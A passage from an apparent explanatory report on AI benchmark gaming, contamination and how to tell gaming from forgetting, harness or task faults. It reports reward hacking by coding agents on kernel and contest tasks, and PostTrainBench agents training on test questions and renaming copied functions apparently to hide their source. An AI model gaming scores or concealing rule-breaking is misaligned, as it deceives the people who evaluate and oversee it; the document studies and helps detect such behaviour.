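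The researchers also completed two other runs of AIDE², which accepted two and four rewrites, but the outside results come from this run alone.

### Faster kernels that don't speed up training

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor. Agents usually optimize kernels by timing them in isolation, but a faster kernel is useful only if it speeds up the larger program that calls it.

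An earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, reprinted with SpecBench, measured reward hacking on two kinds of task. Three models each optimized 43 kernels in isolation, and the researchers then put the results into full training workloads. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel ran faster in isolation but training ran no faster, or failed. The rate was 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex and 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. On ten contest programming problems, where the agent saw some of the test cases and the researchers scored it on all of them, the rates were 43.3%, 55.7% and 33.3%. GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate on kernels but the highest on contest problems, although the margins of error on the contest problems are wide. A model's rate on one kind of task may therefore be a poor predictor of its behavior on another.

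Longer searches widened the gap between gains in isolation and gains in training. After 10 steps, the share of kernel tasks with a gain in isolation was 26.4 points higher than the share with a gain in training. After 100 steps, it was 57.8 points higher. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a proxy becomes less reliable as optimization continues.

The researchers also had the model review its own search for signs of gaming. When it did so at random on 15% of steps, the gaming rate on kernels fell from 78.5% to 61.5%, but reviews on 10% or 20% of steps brought no improvement. Chance may have played a part, since it's hard to see why only 15% would work. Reviewing after each new best score lowered the gaming rate on kernels to 59.1% but raised it on the contest problems from 44.1% to 64.8%.

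The kernel rates are much higher than the roughly 30% that Gallego found. A full training workload is a more demanding test than Gallego's held-out configuration, partly for reasons unrelated to gaming. If a kernel takes up 5% of a training step, doubling its speed makes the whole step only about 2.6% faster, and timing noise could easily hide that.

Srikanth and colleagues ran a similar check on their self-rewriting agent, using 38 combinations of a kernel and a model to train. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but kept less than half of that speedup in training, or if it crashed in training. The reward hacking rate was 55% for the starting version, 39% for version 47 and 32% for version 85. Weco's own hand-built agent also had a rate of 39%.

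The number of cases counted as reward hacking fell from 21 of 38 to 15 in version 47 and 12 in version 85, so the last step is a difference of only three cases. The overall drop is about two standard errors if the 38 cases are independent, but they probably aren't, because the same kernel can appear in more than one model. The rate would also fall if an agent sped up fewer kernels, because a kernel that is no faster in isolation can't count as reward hacking.

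If the drop is real, it may have been caused by an instruction that version 85 adds to every request for code. The instruction reminds the model that hidden data will determine the score and asks for solutions that generalize. Srikanth and colleagues don't claim to know which rewrite made the difference. In the recitation study, hard-coding also stopped after the researchers told the agents about the held-out recordings, but three other things had changed by then.

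### Models trained for a single benchmark

The agents discussed so far improved programs. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents train language models instead. Each agent received a small base model, one target benchmark, one graphics processor and ten hours. It could use any method and any data except the benchmark's test questions.

The best-known result is on BFCL, a benchmark for function calling, which means turning a request into a correctly formed command for another piece of software. An agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's general-purpose version scored 67%. Later agents have also beaten official versions on BFCL. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists one that reached 93.5%, compared with 84.0% for the official version of the same base model, but the official version scored higher on the six other benchmarks.

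Rank and colleagues warn that ten hours of training for BFCL alone produces a more specialized model. But they scored each model only on its target benchmark, and no one appears to have tested these models on a second function-calling benchmark. The 89% could reflect a real skill at calling functions, familiarity with one subset of BFCL, or both. PostTrainBench v1.2, the version that *RSI-Prime* (2026) uses, no longer includes BFCL.

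A second benchmark would be especially useful here because a large part of the gains may come from format. Averaged over all seven target benchmarks, the base models scored 7.5% with no examples in the prompt and 18.1% with a few. The best agent's models scored 23.2%. About two thirds of that agent's gain was therefore available without any training, just by showing the model what an answer should look like. (BFCL is an exception, since examples barely raised the base models' scores there.)

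The agents also broke the rules. An AI judge audited the runs, and flagged runs received the base model's score. In an extended set of runs, the judge raised 23 flags against five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest average score, received 12 of them in 84 runs. In one case, it renamed functions in copied test problems, apparently to hide where they came from. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on BFCL's test questions. The 89% presumably comes from a run that the judge passed, but the judge can make mistakes.

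Some of the flagged methods involved no copying. Claude Opus 4.6 looked at which BFCL questions its model got wrong and wrote training examples to match those failures. A search for leaked questions would not detect this, but a held-out benchmark could show whether the model had learned anything that works on other tests.

PostTrainBench contains two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and AIME 2025, but AIME is a poor check on training for GSM8K because it is too hard for these small models. Even the best agent reached only 5% when it trained for AIME directly, so a gain transferred from GSM8K would barely show.

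Other training studies do report both scores, with mixed results. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* cites the finding behind IFBench, a benchmark for following instructions, that models trained on a small set of automatically checkable constraints did poorly on new ones. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the result depends on the stage of training. Fine-tuning on examples raised scores within the training domain and lowered them outside it. Reinforcement learning then restored the scores outside the domain if it started from a suitable checkpoint. A developer who stopped after fine-tuning would have seen the scores diverge, even though a later stage could reverse this.

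Robinson (2026), in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, reports a case in which the gains carried over. Robinson works for Mercor, which was testing the value of its own training data. The company trained an open model, GLM-4.7, on the development tasks of APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work, and the model rose from 17th to 4th place on that benchmark's leaderboard. Its scores also rose on three benchmarks that Mercor hadn't trained it on:

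- from 26.5% to 34.6% on Toolathalon, which tests long tasks with many software tools
- from 52.5% to 58.2% on APEX, which tests professional reasoning without tools
- from 55.0% to 62.7% on GDPval, where experts judge finished work (a single run)

Scores on two general knowledge and science benchmarks stayed flat. This roughly fits Campbell and Fiske's requirements for a real but specific skill, which should produce gains on related tests and none on unrelated ones. The APEX gains were mostly in medicine and law, although the training tasks included no medicine. In one medical task, both models chose the right kinds of tests, but only the trained one kept the important details in its final answer.

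Keeping details is useful in professional work, but it also earns points from any grader that counts details, so APEX and GDPval might both reward longer answers. The gain on Toolathalon is harder to explain that way. Robinson reports the APEX-Agents improvement as a change in rank, which isn't enough to calculate how much of it transferred. No control model was trained on other agent tasks, so the results don't show whether the gains depended on Mercor's data or whether training on any similar tasks would have raised all three scores.

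## Results from released models whose training is not disclosed

The researchers in the experiments above knew which score each agent or model had optimized, but outsiders who test a released model seldom do. If they tested the coding model from the earlier example, they would see that it scored 80% on benchmark A and 40% on benchmark B, but not that it started at 50% on both. If B is harder than A, a model that nobody had trained on A could get the same scores.

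Without the starting checkpoint, outsiders have only the final scores on the two benchmarks and cannot measure how much each score changed during training. They also cannot train a control copy, so they have to compare the model with other companies' models, which differ in size and training data and may have gamed the same benchmark. Finally, they have to assume which benchmark the developer optimized, usually a public one that companies quote in their announcements.

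### A private twin of GSM8K

By 2024, GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, was an obvious benchmark to check for gaming. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a private benchmark modeled on it. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers dropped another 170 to make the answers about as large as GSM8K's, because models do worse with bigger numbers.

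GSM1k closely matched GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem identified the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, while guessing would give 20%. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two models whose training data predates GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets, but models that old solve so few of these problems that a difference would have been hard to detect.

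Newer models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. With about 1,200 questions in each set, the standard error of the gap is about 2 points for a model that solves half of them, so chance could explain a gap of 2 or 3 points but not easily one of 8. Zhang and colleagues therefore put more weight on whole families of models. Almost every Phi and Mistral model, whatever its size, did better on GSM8K than on GSM1k. Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama models showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k.

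A leading model may show no gap because its developer kept GSM8K out of the training data more carefully, or because the model is good enough to solve new problems whether or not it had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, the absence of a gap is only weak evidence that a model's training data was free of contamination.

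A model could show a gap and still be capable at mathematics. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K but still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size. ConStat had estimated that Phi-2's GSM8K score was about 36 points higher than its MathQA score predicted. Since Phi-2's score fell by only about 6 points on GSM1k's new problems in the style of GSM8K, most of the 36 points probably came from something the two benchmarks share, such as the chance to write out the reasoning.

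To find out whether leaked questions caused the gaps, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions, since models tend to assign a higher probability to text they have trained on. Models with larger gaps tended to assign the text a higher probability, but the rank correlation was only 0.36 (the paper also gives this figure as an r²). Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps but assigned the questions a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a reward model that scored individual reasoning steps, which may have given it information about GSM8K's solutions without exposing it to the questions. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though their training data contained a few GSM8K problems. The researchers suggest that some developers collected data resembling GSM8K or chose checkpoints by their GSM8K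 scores.

Later comparisons have made the size of the effect less certain. ConStat, using its own new questions, also found an excess of about 8 points for Mistral 7B. But GSM1k failed the stricter matching tests of Haimes and colleagues, and Xiao and Cheng's correction flagged very few models on any benchmark. GSM1k is also a poor check on current models, because Zhang and colleagues committed to publishing it by June 2025.

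### Comparisons by date

A model can't have trained on questions written after its release. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests models on new mathematics contests, usually within hours or days of the event. It also compares scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American high-school contest with 30 problems a year. The 2024 problems had long been online, so they serve as the training benchmark, and the 2025 problems serve as the held-out one.

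The researchers corrected for differences in difficulty between the years by matching scores by rank, as ConStat does, but with human contestants in place of reference models. If the top 10% of contestants scored at least 60% in 2024 and at least 50% in 2025, a model that scores 50% on the 2025 problems should score about 60% on the 2024 problems. Contestants take each contest before its problems are public, so leaked questions are much less likely to have inflated their scores.

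Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this correction predicted. QwQ-Preview-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, exceeded its predicted score by about 40 points. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest whose problems are less likely to be in training data.

For any one model, an excess of 10 or 20 points is weak evidence. With 30 questions a year and a score near 50%, the difference between two years has a standard error of about 13 points from the choice of questions alone, or somewhat less after using the human results to adjust for shared difficulty. The 40-point excess is hard to explain by the choice of questions alone. Finding an excess in many models adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all answered the same 60 problems. If the 2024 problems happened to suit language models better than people, every model's score would look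 inflated.

A new contest can also include problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, mostly the easier ones, but of only one HMMT 2025 problem. Familiar problems in the held-out set raise a model's score on it, which makes the gap between its scores on the two benchmarks too small.

LiveCodeBench allows the same comparison for programming because each of its problems has a publication date. An evaluator can score a model separately on problems published before and after the end of its training data. If contamination is the cause of a drop in scores, each model's drop should start at its own cutoff date, whereas an increase in problem difficulty should lower all models' scores starting in the same month.

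A benchmark held out by date is held out only for models that predate it. GPT-5 scored 95.0% on AIME 2025, but OpenAI released it about six months after the contest, so the contest's date doesn't rule out that the model trained on the problems. New contests keep appearing, but they are becoming too easy for the best models. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% over four contests from 2025, and Balunovic and colleagues expected that contests with numerical answers might stop distinguishing the best models as early as 2026.

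Their results also show that a raw gap between two contests can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.2% on AIME 2025 and 67.5% on HMMT 2025, a difference of almost 17 points. The figures for the top 1% of human contestants were 84.4% and 66.8%. The two contests attract different entrants, so the match between the model and human figures may be partly a coincidence, but contamination isn't necessary to explain the model's 17-point gap.

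### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

The same problem affects a popular coding comparison, between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) introduced 1,865 software tasks from 41 code projects, some of which would take a professional engineer hours or days. With one harness for every model, each of the widely used models tested solved less than 45% of the tasks on the first attempt. Companies were reporting much higher scores on SWE-bench Verified, but the difference doesn't necessarily measure gaming on that older benchmark, because task difficulty and the choice of harness can also affect scores.

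Deng and Da designed SWE-bench Pro to be substantially harder than SWE-bench Verified, and companies often run Verified with their own harnesses. A fair comparison requires running the same model in the same harness on both benchmarks, then correcting for difficulty.

A simple formula shows how much difficulty alone can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model a score as

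score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly the score rises with capability. A model scores 50% when C = D. Suppose α = 1 for both benchmarks and D is 1.4 units higher for the harder one. Models that haven't gamed either benchmark would score as follows.

| Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark | Gap |
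|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 14 points |
| 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| 95% | 82% | 13 points |

A 30-point gap is therefore unremarkable for a model that scores 80% on the easier benchmark. If that model scored only 30% on the harder one while its peers scored 50%, the 20-point shortfall would be worth investigating. The shortfall might still come from a real specialization in short repairs, or from faulty tasks in one of the sets.

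Deng and Da kept part of Pro private, including tasks from commercial code. A model's scores on the public and private parts are more comparable than its scores on Pro and Verified, because the two parts have the same authors and similar tasks. But commercial code may simply be harder than open-source code, so this comparison also needs reference models.

Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, then used each model's estimated capability to predict its score on SWE-bench Verified, which gives a rough correction for capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues interpret this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google on images. A higher score than predicted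 may therefore reflect a real skill instead of gaming.

### FrontierMath's held-out problems

FrontierMath is unusually useful for this kind of comparison because the public knows which company had access to which problems. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, which consists of very difficult math problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it originally commissioned and can see their solutions, except for about 50 that Epoch AI holds back. In the LessWrong discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the material. Epoch AI can use the held-out problems to check the scores without relying on that agreement.

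In Tiers 1–3, the benchmark's main set, OpenAI can read all 290 private problems but has solutions to only 237. The other 53 are the holdout, though a company could still write its own solutions to them or use them as a guide when choosing training data. In Tier 4, the hardest set, OpenAI has 28 problems with their solutions, and the holdout is the other 20, which it can't see.

Epoch AI has published results for three OpenAI models in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

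| Model and set | Problems with solutions at OpenAI | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (solved in at least one of two runs) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

In Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro's result showed no evidence of overfitting, which is correct, but the result isn't good evidence against overfitting either. If the two groups of problems were equally hard, a difference as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The held-out problems are therefore probably easier for these models, and an easier held-out set can hide overfitting to the other problems.

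Scores from models whose developers lack access to the problems could help correct for a difference in difficulty between the two sets. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a model solved 20% of the problems OpenAI has and 60% of the held-out ones, a difference of −40 points. GPT-5.4 Pro's difference of −30 points would then suggest a 10-point advantage on the problems OpenAI has. If the other model's difference were also −30 points, there would be no sign of an advantage. Epoch AI's posts on GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro report separate scores for the two sets only for OpenAI's models.

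The 10-point gap on Tiers 1–3 is in the direction that gaming would produce, but Epoch AI reports that it isn't statistically significant. With only 53 held-out problems, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −5 to +25 points. A holdout this small can detect flagrant gaming but would usually miss a 10-point advantage.

Access hasn't guaranteed OpenAI the top score. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's model scored 88% on Tier 4, against about 75% for GPT-5.5. This doesn't show whether access helped OpenAI, since GPT-5.5 might have scored lower without it.

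The Decoder's figures use a corrected version of FrontierMath, while the splits in the table come from the old one. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If some of those errors were wrong official answers, they could expose memorization in the same way as the faulty transcripts in the speech recognition study.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the corrected Tier 4, which has 43 problems. Missing only about one problem leaves almost no room for a gap in scores, so this set now provides little information about the strongest models.

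### A test across many benchmarks

Ho and colleagues also asked whether models appear more capable on the benchmarks that laboratories report than on others. They found only a small difference, which is evidence against the idea that gaming greatly inflates the scores of leading models in general. The researchers work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. DeepMind funded the study and is one of the laboratories concerned.

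The test has five steps.

1. Label a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight AI companies has published a score on it. SWE-bench Verified gets the label, for example, and SimpleBench doesn't.
2. Keep only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because those without the label tend to be newer and harder. This left nine optimized-for benchmarks, which Ho and colleagues compared with the ten others that had scores for the most models.
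3. Fit the formula to each group separately, which gives every model two capability estimates.
4. Put one benchmark, the anchor, in both groups, because the two scales would otherwise have no common zero point. Repeat the fits with each benchmark as the anchor.
5. Subtract the second estimate from the first and average over models and anchors.

The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks. Ho and colleagues equate this with a sixth of a year of AI progress, though at their overall rate of 0.55 units a year it is closer to a fifth. The difference is small compared with several years of progress, but it matters more when comparing rival models. GPT-5 is only 0.14 units above o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and the top ten models in the study are within about 0.2 units of one another.

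Any two groups of benchmarks will give slightly different estimates, so the researchers checked whether 0.12 was unusual. For each anchor, they randomly divided the other benchmarks into two equal groups 100 times, repeating the fits and recording the difference each time. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so random groups often differed by as much as the real ones.

The test found no significant evidence of gaming, but it had little power to detect any. If the random differences roughly follow a normal distribution, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that the gap would have had to reach about 0.19 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress, to be significant at the 5% level. Repeating the test with different anchors doesn't add much information, because every repetition uses nearly the same benchmarks and models.

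A small average can also include large individual cases. If 90 of 100 models had no inflation and the other ten had 1.2 units each, the average would be only 0.12, but those ten models would appear more than two years ahead of their real capability. Similarly, if a developer games one of a model's nine optimized-for benchmarks, even a large excess on that benchmark barely raises the model's capability estimate, because the estimate also depends on the other eight.

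Gaming that helped all models equally would be even harder to detect. The formula estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores. If training on a benchmark raised every model by the same 0.5 units, the fit would treat the benchmark as 0.5 units easier and leave the capability estimates almost unchanged. The 0.12 units therefore mostly reflect differences in how much models gained from gaming, and can't measure a gain they all share. ConStat has the same weakness when all its reference models are contaminated.

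The label is also a rough guide to what companies optimized for. A single published score puts a benchmark in the optimized-for group for every model, including those whose developers ignored it. A company can also optimize for a benchmark that it never mentions. Both errors shrink any difference between the two groups.

Ho and colleagues excluded models that developers had heavily optimized for one benchmark, along with the many agents built for SWE-bench Verified, because such models would distort a scale meant to measure general progress. This also removes the most likely cases of gaming before the test begins. The rule excludes models like OpenHands LM, whose 30-point gain on SWE-bench Verified didn't carry over to LiveCodeBench.

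## Why the second score can fall without gaming

A model's score on B can fall after training on A for reasons other than gaming. The drop may be due to chance, or B may measure a different capability. A developer should also check whether the training damaged other skills, whether the software misread the model's answers, whether B's tasks are faulty, and whether the model knows A's format but not B's.

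### Forgetting

Training a model on a narrow set of tasks can damage skills that the training doesn't exercise. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen even when the gain on A is real. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning taught models new tasks but made them substantially worse at old ones. A method that adapts the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) reached similar accuracy on the new tasks with 93% less forgetting on average.

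*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) also found that well-chosen training settings gave similar gains with little or no forgetting, including in a 14-billion-parameter model. Most of the forgetting appeared on tests where the model writes out an answer, such as code and mathematics, while scores on multiple-choice tests like MMLU stayed comparatively stable. A coding benchmark is therefore likely to show forgetting that a multiple-choice benchmark would miss.

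A model may still have the skill a second benchmark tests even when its score drops. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) describes an earlier study that found that fine-tuning skews how a model infers which task it is facing, rather than erasing its abilities. For example, a model trained to repair large programs might treat a short puzzle as a repair job and fail it, even though it could solve the puzzle with clearer instructions.

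*Synthesis by Design* (2025) looked for forgetting question by question. After fine-tuning on synthetic data, Qwen-2-7B fell from 46.2% to 39.7% on MATH. About 9.1% of the problems went from right to wrong, so about 2.6% must have gone from wrong to right. The paper takes the 9.1% as support for forgetting because it exceeds the net drop of 6.5 points. But the share of problems that went from right to wrong can never be smaller than the net drop, whatever the cause. Reading the model's answers to those problems is more useful, since they may show what went wrong.

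Forgetting can explain why a score fell, but not why it failed to rise. In the earlier example, the coding model's score on B fell from 50% to 40%, while a genuine gain would have raised it to about 70%. Suppose the developer retrains the model with gentler settings, and it scores the same 80% on A but 50% on B. Forgetting then accounts for 10 of the missing 30 points and leaves the other 20 unexplained.

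### Changes in how the score is measured

A score also depends on the software that finds the final answer in the model's text. In a small experiment from 2026, a researcher collected 500 answers to GSM8K problems from a model with half a billion parameters and scored them with three common rules. Accepting the right number anywhere in the text gave 38%, taking the last number gave 27%, and reading only the text inside the requested answer tags gave 9%. Using an AI judge, which the researcher had checked by hand on a separate sample of 50 answers, the researcher estimated the accuracy at 28%.

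Training can raise or lower a score that depends on answer format by changing how the model formats its answers. When the researcher rewarded the model under the tag rule, which gives credit only to correct answers in the requested tags, its score rose from 10% to 27%, while the share of answers in those tags rose from 42% to 89%. About 24% of the tagged answers were right before training and 30% afterward, so roughly two thirds of the gain came from using the tags more often.

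Another run rewarded the model under the last-number rule. Its score by that rule rose from 26.5% to 32.5% when answers were sampled at random from the model's probabilities. On a separate test of 50 problems, where the model always produced its most probable next word, judged accuracy fell from 46% before training to 32% after. That fall was only seven answers, and the researcher used a single seed, so it could be chance. The comparison of the three marking rules is more reliable because all three were applied to the same 500 answers.

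Larger models have similar problems. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes tests by Epoch AI in which one model's score on GPQA Diamond varied from 74% to 80% depending on the test settings. Another model, GLM-4.6, scored about 80% through some companies' servers and below 40% through others. The causes included cut-off responses and token limits (caps on answer length) that were lower than advertised. Even a fixed limit can distort a before-and-after comparison. If practice on A teaches the coding model to reason at greater length, B's limit may cut off solutions that would have fitted before.

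For agents, the harness can matter even more. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, GPT-6 Astra received scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the lower score to its Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness, which produced the higher score, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. These are each harness's best scores, and they come from different reasoning settings. With both at the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

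An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed the same effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after the company changed two settings. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

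ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical minimal conditions and the Provider Adapter to test what a model can do with its developer's own features. Because the harnesses serve different purposes, a score from one shouldn't be compared with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness.

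A developer who preserves reasoning on A but not on B could see a gap of more than 30 points without any gaming. Keeping both harnesses fixed throughout training removes much of this problem, but training can still make a model more dependent on a feature that only A's harness has. If the model learns on A to keep its plans in its hidden reasoning, it may do worse than before on B, where the harness discards that reasoning.

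### Faulty tasks in the second benchmark

A correct answer can also fail because the task is faulty. SWE-bench Verified uses hidden tests to decide whether a model's bug fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Because of how the tasks were chosen, that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the roughly 82 faulty tasks still make up 16% of it.

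In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required submissions to match details of the official solution. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one task's description covered only one of the three bugs its tests covered.

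A model that has seen the official solution has an advantage on such tasks, because it can reproduce the name the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included, from memory, the software version that had introduced it. If B contains many such tasks, a contaminated model can outscore an uncontaminated one on B, even though B was supposed to expose contamination.

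OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Human-supervised AI agents flagged 27.4% of them as broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 34.1% broken. Some tasks have tests that check too little, which raises scores instead of lowering them because incomplete fixes pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, this was the fault the engineers chose most often.

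By the engineers' count, then, about 25% of the tasks had a different main fault, one that should usually make correct solutions fail. Yet the best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, so it failed fewer than 20%. It must have passed some of these faulty tasks, either by a good guess or by knowing the official solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

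Constant faults in B make gains look smaller, but they can't turn a gain into a loss. Suppose 30% of B's tasks fail every correct solution. If capability rises from 50% to 80%, the score rises from 35% to 56%, which is 21 points instead of 30. For the score to fall, the model must lose points that it used to earn on faulty tasks, perhaps because it now chooses different function names.

### Unequal preparation

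Training on A also teaches a model what A's questions look like and how to answer them, while B's format may remain unfamiliar. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). The term means using knowledge of an evaluation's tasks during training, for example by adding exercises in the same format, without training on the test questions themselves. They consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but show that it distorts comparisons between models.

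One study compared 56 models and adjusted for the computing power used to train them. Models trained after November 2023 scored higher than older ones, by 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same material related to each benchmark, including about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant.

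Changing the format was enough to produce a similar lead on other benchmarks. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage when the software took the most probable continuation as the model's answer. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models outscored older ones. Memorized questions are an unlikely explanation, because the questions were the same in both formats.

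A model's score can therefore rise on A and stay flat on B because the model learned how to answer A's kind of question. Its capability hasn't increased, but its new score on A may still be accurate. The old score may have been too low because the model hadn't yet learned to apply that capability to A's questions.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested equal preparation on a larger scale. In their method, train-before-test, every model receives the same fine-tuning on a benchmark's training questions before it takes the test. They applied it to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, then measured how well the benchmarks agreed on the ranking of the models. Their measure was Kendall's tau, which, ignoring ties, is

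τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The average tau rose from 0.52 without the fine-tuning to 0.76 with it, which means that two benchmarks agreed on the order of 88% of model pairs, on average, instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between GSM8K and MathQA, the two benchmarks on which the ConStat study found Phi-2's 36-point excess, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Much of the disagreement between these benchmarks apparently came from unequal preparation.

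Fine-tuning every model on A can erase the advantage of a model that had gamed A, so a developer should record the original scores first. The method also requires access to the models' weights and a supply of training questions. The study used models with at most 14 billion parameters and mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, and it excluded six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly. It therefore provides little evidence about how well equal preparation would work for agents on long tasks.

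### A diagnostic sequence

A developer can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Wherever possible, they should run the checks in the table on both the starting model and the trained model. If a new setting raises both models' scores on B by the same amount, the divergence hasn't changed.

| Check | Points to an innocent cause | Keeps gaming likely |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun B under A's harness | The trained model recovers on B, so the harness was probably responsible | B stays low |
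| Inspect B's failures item by item | Many answers are correct but rejected, unreadable or cut off | The answers are wrong, which could also mean forgetting |
| Read A's transcripts | The model does the intended work | The model copies answers or interferes with the tests |
| Close the suspected loophole and rescore A | The gain on A remains | Much of the gain disappears |
| Fine-tune briefly on B's format | The expected gain appears on B | The gain still doesn't appear, or appears equally in the starting model |
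| Add a third benchmark | Its score rises with A's | Its score stays flat or falls, as B's did |

Rerunning B under A's harness gives the model the same tools, memory and token limit on both benchmarks. A quicker first step is to mark B's saved answers again with A's extraction rule, if the two formats allow it. OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 experiment is a useful example because it changed specific settings and left the games unchanged. However, if A's harness contains a loophole, using it for B can let the model exploit the loophole on both benchmarks, and B's score will recover because of the exploit.

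The best tasks to inspect first are those that the starting model passed and the trained model failed. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI asked engineers to judge each flagged task from its description, tests and reference solution before they looked at the automated analysis. A developer should also inspect some successes. The SWE-bench Verified audit selected tasks that a model had trouble solving, so it was unlikely to find tests that let wrong answers through.

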